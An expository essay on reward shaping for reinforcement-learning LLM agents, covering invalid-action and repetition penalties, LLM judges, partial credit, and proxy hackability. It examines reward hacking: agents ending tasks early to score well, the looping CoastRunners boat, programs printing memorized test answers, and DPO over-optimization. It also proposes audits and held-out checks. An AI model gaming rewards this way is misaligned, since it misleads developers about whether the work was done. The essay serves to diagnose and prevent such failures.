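A language model's output may contain no readable command. It may contain a command that is unavailable, as when the agent tries to cool a mug without standing at the fridge. Or it may contain a command that the environment accepts but that achieves nothing, such as a second "look".

A single penalty can cover both unreadable output and unavailable commands. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) deducts 0.1 for "invalid actions generated by the agent", which could mean either fault or both. Reported rates of invalid actions can also combine the two. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts both faults as invalid in ALFWorld but only unreadable output in WebShop, because the shop ignores an unavailable click and returns the same page. Its invalid-action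 rates of around 0.1% in WebShop and 3% to 4% in ALFWorld therefore aren't comparable.

Cheng and colleagues found that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not advance the task. Some of these were presumably invalid, but a penalty for invalid actions doesn't affect the rest. Their method, GraphGPO, merges the attempts at a task into a graph of states and measures how far each state is from success. An action that leads the agent in a circle then gets less credit than one that brings it closer to success. At least one attempt must succeed, since otherwise there is no distance to measure.

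Agents can also issue unavailable commands because they lack information. Cheng and colleagues considered ALFWorld's observations incomplete, so they added the agent's location and the objects it was holding. With this change, agents trained with GRPO completed 77.9% of tasks and those trained with GiGPO completed 90.9%, compared with 72.8% and 86.7% in the earlier results that Dupty and colleagues quote. The runs were separate, so other differences may have contributed. But if an agent doesn't know where it is, telling it probably helps more than a 0.1-point penalty.

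In ALFWorld, an illegal action leaves the state unchanged, as Wei and colleagues note, so it wastes one of the agent's 50 steps. With discounting, this delay can lower the score by more than the explicit penalty does. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO, uses a success reward of 10, a penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor (gamma) of 0.95. If success is ten steps away, one wasted step reduces its discounted value from 5.99 to 5.69, a loss of three times the penalty. A failed attempt has no success reward to delay, so only the explicit penalty lowers its score.

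### How large the penalties are

RL4VLM deducts 1 point for each invalid action and gives a bonus of 50 for success. GraphGPO's ALFWorld setup deducts 0.1 and gives 10 for success, so its penalty is half as large relative to the success bonus. An agent that takes only invalid actions for 50 steps would lose 50 points under RL4VLM, equal to the success bonus, and 5 points under GraphGPO, half the success bonus.

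Without discounting or subgoal points, the worst possible success still outranks a failure with no invalid actions, as it does under TCPO's rule. The margin is 1 point on RL4VLM's scale and 5.1 points on GraphGPO's. GraphGPO's scale would preserve this order with a limit of up to 100 steps.

A modest penalty doesn't guarantee valid behaviour. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a penalty of 0.1, its only reward before the end of an attempt, but its PPO baseline "collapsed to invalid actions late in training". The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 44.4%. The cause of the collapse is unclear, but once every attempt consists only of invalid actions, they all score −5, and the agent can't learn from the penalty which attempt was better.

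The nominal size of a penalty can also be misleading in group-relative training. Suppose three attempts score 10, 0 and −0.1, and the last failed with one invalid action. Their advantages are 1.15, −0.57 and −0.59, so the invalid action barely lowers the last attempt's advantage. If the group contains only the two failures, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 whatever the size of the penalty, as also happens with ProCredit's credit for progress. This can occur whenever the penalty is added to the score before normalization. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows GiGPO in applying penalties before it normalizes the credit for single steps. However, it normalizes over a whole batch, which should preserve more of the difference in scale.

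In a preference pair, too, a penalty of any size is enough to break a tie.

### Penalizing repeated observations

Dupty and colleagues penalize an agent whenever the environment returns an observation that it has already returned in the same attempt. The program stores each distinct observation and checks for an exact text match. If an attempt has $L$ observations, including the first, and $U$ of them are distinct, the total penalty is

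$$k\,(L-U)$$

where $k$ is 1/40 of the success reward. An attempt with 51 observations, 41 of them distinct, loses a quarter of the value of a success.

ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens." to every unavailable command. The agent isn't penalized the first time because this text is new, but any later unavailable command brings the same reply and a penalty, even if the agent hasn't tried that command before. This lets the agent test a rule once and discourages further violations. However, a second failure with a different command may also be informative, since it shows that this command doesn't work either. The agent is still penalized because the text match compares only the replies.

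The rule also penalizes accepted actions that reveal nothing new. The earlier attempt that repeats "look" 50 times would lose at least 49/40 of the success reward, whereas a penalty for invalid actions wouldn't reduce its reward at all. But some useful actions repeat an observation too. An agent that checks the fridge before it finds the mug has to go back to the fridge to chill the mug, and is penalized if the fridge's description hasn't changed.

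Dupty and colleagues report that setting the penalty $k$ to 1/10 of the success reward destabilized training and that 1/100 did no better than the baseline. At 1/40, penalties over 50 steps can total up to 1.25 times the success reward, so a success with more than 40 repeated observations would rank below a failure with none, though such a success must be rare.

The most informative experiment compared two PPO agents trained for 100 steps each, with identical settings except for the penalty. The table also compares the agent from the full training run with a GiGPO agent that Dupty and colleagues trained without the repetition penalty. All figures are for familiar rooms, with 128 attempts per agent. An action's preconditions are the conditions that make it available, such as standing at the fridge.

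| Measure | PPO, no repetition penalty | PPO with penalty | GiGPO | Full training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 89.1% | 95.3% |
| Moves to a location already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Attempts that found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Actions with preconditions satisfied | 68.0% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
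| Violations after the first, per attempt | 9.87 | 4.65 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the controlled comparison, the penalty raised success by almost 19 percentage points in familiar rooms and 18 in new ones. Halfway through training, both agents completed about 21% of their attempts, but the penalized agent already repeated far fewer observations. This is consistent with wider exploration leading to the later gain, although there was only one training run per setting.

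In one task in a new room, both agents had to chill a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and both picked up a mug within their first three steps. The penalized agent then went to the fridge and finished the task in eight steps. The other agent kept issuing a command for the place where it already stood, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens."

The comparison with GiGPO is less direct because the training algorithms differ. In familiar rooms, the penalized agent succeeded in 95.3% of attempts and GiGPO in 89.1%, a difference of eight attempts. In new rooms, the gap grew to 94.5% against 82.8%. The penalized agent searched more places and returned to fewer of them, but its individual actions were no more likely to be valid. It satisfied preconditions slightly less often than GiGPO in familiar rooms and slightly more often in new ones.

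In familiar rooms, the penalized agent committed 41 violations and GiGPO committed 37. Of the penalized agent's violations, 18 were the first in their attempt and so exempt from the penalty, compared with 11 of GiGPO's. The penalized agent repeated failed commands only 10 times, compared with 19 for GiGPO. In new rooms, the penalized agent had fewer first violations than GiGPO, 21 against 25, so its higher count in familiar rooms is weak evidence that the exemption encouraged them.

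Dupty and colleagues also report invalid-action rates of 2.79% for their agent and 4.08% for GiGPO, which they take as a sign that their agent understands the environment better. These rates are hard to reconcile with the precondition figures. They include unreadable output, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the average length of a GiGPO attempt also differs, from 32 steps in this comparison to 15 in the precondition analysis. The precondition analysis is more detailed, and it supports the narrower conclusion that the agent learned to stop repeating itself.

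Even that explanation is weaker for WebShop. The penalized agent succeeded on 78.3% of tasks there, against a published 65.0% for GiGPO, but it repeated actions at a rate only 2.4 points lower than the GiGPO agent they trained themselves.

### When a penalty favours inaction

A penalty for invalid actions is a reasonable tie-breaker between two successful attempts, because the agent with fewer rejected commands probably did the job more cleanly. The same holds for two failed attempts that made equal, substantial progress. The developer should compare success first, progress second and invalid actions last, so that penalties can never outweigh completed work.

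Breaking ties by counting invalid actions becomes harmful when neither attempt made any progress. Suppose one agent searches 12 cabinets for a mug without finding it and writes three unavailable commands along the way, while another repeats "look" until it runs out of steps. Neither has met any of the task's conditions, so the tie-breaker ranks the idle agent first. This matters most early in training, when failures are common and the agent still needs to discover where things are. The penalized μRTS agents had the same problem, since they could avoid every penalty without harvesting anything.

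A developer could discard such pairs, or rank them by the number of distinct observations, which would put the searching agent first. Dupty and colleagues used their penalty in reinforcement learning, not to build preference pairs, so this is an extrapolation. The count measures exploration rather than progress, and an agent could raise it by opening every kitchen drawer after finding the mug.

Where an agent can end its own attempt, as in AppWorld, it can avoid further penalties of either kind by declaring the task complete. Summing the penalties would favour a failed attempt that stopped after one step over one that kept trying. Dividing by the number of steps would remove some of this advantage, but an agent that gave up after one valid action would still have no penalties.

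## Attempts that score well without completing the task

Even without penalties, an agent can raise its score by stopping early if the score includes a bonus for efficiency. A quick failure can then rank above a slow success. This flaw in the ranking doesn't by itself show that training will teach an agent to fail quickly.

### Progress and speed in one score

BlueLM-GUI is an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. Commercial apps rarely report whether a task is complete, so Ye, Han and colleagues (2026), in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, have a language model judge each training attempt. The judge receives the goal, the agent's outputs and actions, and the screen at every step. The reward is

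$$R(\tau)=0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}}+0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

where $N_{\text{nec}}$ is the number of subgoals the judge considers necessary, $N_{\text{done}}$ is the number the agent reached, and $T$ is the number of steps it took. Ye and colleagues call the first fraction progress and the second quality.

Suppose the task is to compare the price of headphones in two shopping apps and put the cheaper pair in the basket. It has five necessary subgoals: find the headphones in each app, note each price, and put one pair in the basket. The last two columns of the table show two ways the code might differ from the printed formula.

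| Attempt | Subgoals reached | Steps | As printed | Quality capped at 1 | Quality counts only subgoals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the basket by the shortest route | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fills the basket after some detours | 5 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Notes both prices, then stops | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Declares the task complete at once | 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

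The printed formula has no cap and no separate condition for success. Taken literally, it gives the highest score to an agent that ends the attempt at once, which BlueLM-GUI's list of actions allows. The code probably prevents this, since Ye and colleagues describe quality as a measure of how many steps were needed, which fits the last column better. More importantly, under either correction, the attempt that leaves the basket empty still scores higher than the one that fills it in ten steps, so it would be the preferred attempt in a preference pair.

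Under the printed formula, an agent that has reached four subgoals in five steps raises its score by reaching the fifth subgoal only if it does so in one more step. It scores 0.92 if it finishes in six steps and 0.86 if it finishes in seven.

The judge also rates every step as necessary (+1), useless (0) or harmful (−1). These ratings can't correct the ranking of attempts, because the training program rescales them to average zero within each attempt, so they only shift credit between its steps. A rule that put completed attempts first would correct the ranking. The program must already have some measure of success, since it discards groups of attempts whose success rate is too high or too low, but the reward formula doesn't use it.

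Reinforcement learning on real phones still raised BlueLM-GUI's success rate from 74.9% to 82.0% on a benchmark that gives no partial credit. The finished agent also completed 84.9% of tasks in AndroidWorld, a public benchmark in which programs, rather than a language model, check the result. The base model completed 71.1%, and the gain over it reflects all of BlueLM-GUI's training stages.

One likely reason is that failed attempts on a phone tend to be slow. A lost agent may keep tapping until the 20-step limit, which lowers both its progress and its quality. The ranking is wrong only when a failed attempt is quick and completes most of the task. Ye and colleagues didn't compare this formula with another, so it is unclear how often that happened or how much harm it did.

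The first version of the judge gave one overall verdict and passed any attempt that met at least one of several conditions. The revised version checked a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screen, and required all of them to hold. It also judged each attempt five times instead of once. With the revised judge, success after training rose from 72.5% to 77.4%, a gain of about 7 of the benchmark's 150 tasks. This suggests that the first judge was passing some attempts it should have failed. The evidence is indirect because the stricter conditions and the repeated judging were introduced together, and success after training doesn't measure how often the judge agrees with a person.

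### How often judges miss the useful steps

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested judges more directly in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, using 462 recorded ALFWorld attempts. The judges scored each action, so the results don't show how well they would rank whole attempts.

The labels came from the recorded state of the environment. Actions that achieved a subgoal were milestones, and actions that changed nothing and brought no new information were no-ops. Six judges then scored every action between 0 and 1. Three were decision models, which return a choice or a probability instead of text, and three were general language models answering the same questions.

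If an attempt contains four milestones, a perfect judge gives them its four highest scores. For five of the judges, the table shows the share of milestones missing from the top places and the share of no-ops missing from the bottom places.

| Judge | Milestones missed | No-ops missed |
|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.2 (decision model) | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, from its yes/no probabilities | 41.8% | 51.3% |
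| Qwen3.8-27B, from a written score | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT Decisions (decision model) | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, from a written score | 54.1% | 78.4% |

Even the best of these judges missed more than a third of the milestones, although it had access to the whole attempt and the task took place in a simple text environment. Some of the misses may be harmless. For example, a judge that gives a high score to walking to the microwave hasn't made a serious mistake, even though that step isn't a milestone.

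The sixth judge, JEV, scored milestones 0.36 higher than no-ops in the same attempt when asked whether the action had helped, but only 0.05 higher when asked whether the task would succeed after the action. When the judge is given the whole attempt, the answer to the second question is the same for every action, so the scores mostly repeat the outcome.

In one attempt, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in the cabinet cold, then took it out, heated it and put it back. JEV first scored each action without access to later steps, and gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet but only 0.20 to opening the microwave. With access to the whole attempt, it gave 0.60 to the cabinet placement and 0.76 to opening the microwave. But the premature placement still scored higher than the necessary walk to the microwave, which got 0.50. EPO's learned scorer could similarly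 overrate placing a warm mug that should be cold.

Imperfect scores can still be useful in training. Liu and colleagues added JEV's scores to group-relative training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained agent completed 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% in earlier published results for training on outcomes alone. When the scores came from the question about eventual success instead, with the same view of the whole attempt, the agent completed only 69.3%. The repeated tests behind these figures varied only the random seed used for testing, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

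Liu and colleagues also combine the signals in a way that limits the damage a bad judge can do. The judge's scores can separate two actions by at most 0.5, while the outcome separates a success from a failure in the same group by about 2 or more, ignoring small penalties for invalid actions. A step that the judge scores low in a successful attempt therefore still gets more credit than one it scores high in a failed attempt. BlueLM-GUI's reward lacks this protection, and Liu and colleagues' method loses it when every attempt in a group fails, because the outcomes are then all the same.

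### From a wrong ranking to a learned exploit

Arithmetic is enough to show that a rule ranks two attempts wrongly, but showing that an agent exploits the rule requires a training run. During that run, the agent has to produce more and more attempts that score well but fail, so that its score rises while its success rate stays flat or falls.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could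 earn by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate reward shaping that isn't potential-based. The game gives points every time the boat hits a target, so circling back to the same targets keeps raising the score. A potential-based reward would give no net reward for a loop back to an earlier state. Counting each target only once would also stop the looping, but the agent might then collect every target and ignore the finish line.

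A developer who trains on preference pairs could make the same mistake more slowly. Pairs can reinforce the loop only if some sampled attempt already contains part of it. But if the developer keeps sampling from the updated agent, the attempts in each round can contain more circling than those in the last.

Evidence for language-model agents is less dramatic. In one small case, the reasoning grades that Wei and colleagues tried in Points24 raised the return but not the success rate. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline in which a judge rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for each logically consistent segment of its reasoning. On the easiest of three sets of synthetic maths problems, this model solved 32.9%, while one rewarded only for correct answers solved 68.4%.

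The untrained model solved 13.4% of the same problems, so rewarding consistency did help, but much less than rewarding the answer, presumably because an argument can be consistent without leading to a solution. Neither result is as clear a case of exploitation as the boat. In both, partial credit failed to turn into success, which could be due to exploitation or just a weak signal.

### Why DeepCoder refuses partial credit

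Some developers avoid giving partial credit because they fear the model will exploit it. DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a programming model released in 2025, was trained with a variant of GRPO. Its reward is 1 if a program passes every sampled test and 0 otherwise. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* explains that the developers keep the 15 hardest tests when a problem has many. It also says they avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says they wanted to prevent behavior such as printing memorized answers to the public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem.

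Suppose a problem has 15 tests and the problem statement includes the answers to three of them. If the reward were the share of tests passed, a program that only prints those three answers would earn 0.2. In a group where every real attempt at a solution crashes and earns 0, this program would score highest, and training would make it more likely. It would earn 0 under DeepCoder's rule, which rewards a program only if it passes every test.

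The worry is reasonable. Luo, Tan and colleagues' headline result is that their model, DeepCoder, scores 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 53.0% for the model they started from. But that comparison can't show what would have happened if they had rewarded the share of tests passed.

DeepCoder's choice is also a poor guide for a developer whose agent nearly always fails, because DeepCoder's starting model already solved about half of such problems. Wang and Ammanabrolu's much weaker agent apparently did better when scored by the share of tests it passed.

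A binary reward also depends on good tests. Luo and colleagues found that some popular datasets had missing or flawed tests, and they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This filter removes tests that reject correct programs but not tests that are too easy, so a wrong program could still earn the full reward.

### Progressive Point Matching

Fu and colleagues keep partial credit and try to stop it from competing with success. Their method, Progressive Point Matching, needs one reference solution for each problem. A language model extracts the solution's intermediate results, such as a lemma in a proof, and the last point on the list is the final answer. If $s$ is the set of results that an attempt has reached so far, its score is

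$$\phi(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(s_i^{\text{ref}}\in s)$$

which is the number of reference points in that set. As with ProCredit's turn rewards, each segment of an attempt earns the increase in $\phi$.

Scoring an attempt by how many parts of the reference solution it contains can rank a failure above a success. Suppose the reference solution has four lemmas and an answer, each worth 1 point. An attempt that proves all four lemmas but gets the wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake earns 4 points. Another attempt that finds the correct answer without using any of the lemmas earns 1.

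Fu and colleagues solve this with what they call shortcutting. They arrange the points in a graph that records how they depend on each other. A point counts as reached if every point that depends on it has been reached, even when the attempt skipped it. Since every other point leads to the answer, they all count as reached when the answer is correct. The second attempt now scores 5, and no failed attempt can score more than 4.

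They then prove that training on this score has the same optimal policies as training on the answer alone, provided some policy can reach the answer with certainty. The highest possible average score is $n$, and only a policy that always succeeds can achieve it. Like ProCredit's guarantee, this one applies only to perfect policies.

Among imperfect policies, the score can still rank the wrong one higher. With five points, a policy that always proves the lemmas but never gets the answer averages 4, while a policy that answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise reaches none of the points averages 3.5. The second policy would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to score higher, or more than 95% of the time if the reference solution had 20 points, because the final answer counts for a smaller share of the score when there are more points. A developer who used $\phi$ only to order preference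 pairs would avoid this problem, because every success would still rank above every failure.

The method also assumes that progress is permanent. That is reasonable for a proof, where a lemma stays proved, but a household robot can undo its progress, for example by taking the mug back out of the cabinet.

In experiments, the benefit depended on how hard the problems were. The table shows success on the synthetic maths problems, where length is the number of steps from the given facts to the answer.

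| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, one total per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, crediting points by segment did slightly worse than rewarding only the answer, but it did far better on the two sets of longer problems.

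A Gemini model did the matching in these runs. To choose a prompt for it, Fu and colleagues gave the trained model longer and longer pieces of the reference solution and measured how often it could finish from there. A good judge's scores should rise with that success rate. Scores from the chosen prompt had a rank correlation of 0.856 with the success rate, compared with 0.768 for an ordinary grading prompt. The test is useful because it compares the judge's scores with actual success, but the prompt was selected for doing well on this test, so 0.856 may somewhat overstate how good the judge is.

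### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gives the general problem a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be a policy's average return under the reward the developer really wants, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its average under the one used in training. The proxy is hackable, within a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

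$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy is hackable under this definition if the developer could move from one policy to another, see the score go up, and get a worse agent. The two policies in the five-point example fit: one averages 4 points and never succeeds, while the other averages 3.5 and succeeds 70% of the time. So a proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every successful attempt above every failed one, because the definition compares averages, and enough near misses can outweigh some successes.

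Skalse and colleagues show that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so it is useless for training. Almost any partial score is therefore hackable in this sense. Knowing that a particular score is hackable is little help in predicting how much harm it will do, because the definition requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and training may never move from one to the other.

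The result is less restrictive for a finite set of policies, such as ten saved versions of an agent, because unhackable proxies that aren't constant always exist for such a set. If the ten versions rank in the same order by score and by success rate, the score is safe for choosing among them, though the two orders may no longer match once the next round of training adds an eleventh.

### Over-optimization in DPO

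DPO can have this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model whose score could rise while quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize forum posts with DPO and two related methods. The quality of the summaries tended to improve at first and then decline as the models moved further from their reference models. The decline often began before the first pass through the training data was complete.

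People made those pairs by comparing single replies, so the finding may not apply exactly to agents and scoring rules. ETO's decline after one or two rounds of DPO is at least consistent with the finding, since ETO ranked attempts by the environment's own results.

Over-optimization can make an agent worse even when all its preference pairs were labelled correctly. A wrong ranking is a separate problem, because it teaches the agent the wrong preference from the start. A developer who sees success fall during DPO can't tell from the fall alone which of the two has happened.

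### Testing the safeguards

Ranking successful attempts above failed ones would fix the BlueLM-GUI example. The slow attempt that filled the basket would beat the quick one that didn't, and speed would matter only between attempts with the same result. Any boat that finished the race would also rank above the one circling in the lagoon. But the rule has no effect when every attempt fails. If no sampled boat finishes, the circling boat ranks first again, just as TCPO's idle attempt beats one that chilled the mug but took invalid actions.

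It also relies on an accurate success signal. In BlueLM-GUI that signal would come from a language model, and the early version of this judge apparently passed attempts that should have failed. Ranking by its verdicts first could make the problem worse, because an attempt passed by mistake would then outrank every genuine near miss.

The developer therefore also needs a check that isn't used in training. AndroidWorld provided one for BlueLM-GUI, since its programs don't miss the same errors as the judge. For the boat, recording whether it crossed the finish line would be enough.

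The check should also use new tasks, because a model can improve on its training tasks while getting worse on others. Fu and colleagues trained one model to imitate the reference solutions to a set of hard maths problems. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.0% on those problems but fell from 51.0% to 9.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition. Their own method beat plain GRPO on the training problems, where it reached 25.8%, and on another competition, but on the 2025 competition it reached 53.5% and GRPO reached 56.0%.

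Held-out checks can show that something went wrong, but someone has to read the pairs to find out which ones caused it. Anyone who compared the two attempts would notice the BlueLM-GUI reversal, and a program that only prints three answers is just as easy to spot, but such pairs can be hard to find. If 5% of the pairs are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 39%. An exploit may be that rare when training begins and become common later, so one audit at the start isn't enough.

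Reviewers can save effort by checking the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. If a reliable success signal is available, a program can list every pair in which a failed attempt was preferred to a successful one. Pairs of two failures need closer review because the partial score alone decides the label. The study of six judges also suggests comparing a judge's scores with labels taken from the environment's recorded state. Liu and colleagues found that the judge's question and view of the attempt that worked best on recorded attempts also trained the best agent, and this comparison takes far fewer resources than a training run.

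Stopping training when the score and the success rate diverge would have caught the problem with the boat, whose score rose though it never finished the course, and probably the problem with graded reasoning in Points24. This check takes more work with DPO, because the loss on a fixed set of pairs can keep falling while the agent gets worse. The developer needs to sample new attempts from saved versions of the agent, score them, and check whether they succeeded.

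Small declines in success rate are hard to detect. On 150 tasks, a rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a drop of 3 or 4 points between two versions could easily be chance. Waiting for a clearer drop means training for longer on a signal that may already be harmful.

The rule can also stop a run that is going well. Fu and colleagues trained a model on problems that it had never solved in 16 attempts. In one run, they limited its reasoning to 4,000 tokens, which was too few to complete any of the problems, so its success rate during training was zero and all of its reward came from intermediate points. A developer watching the two numbers would be unable to tell this from exploitation. Yet when Fu and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens at test time, this model did better than one trained with a limit of 8,000.

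The model with the longer limit had learned to guess an answer and stop early. Fu and colleagues suspect this came from pressure to finish within its limit. Shortcutting wouldn't discourage guessing, since a lucky guess earns every point on the list. So the developer has to measure success under the limits the agent will have in use, because the better of these two models looked like a complete failure under the training limits.
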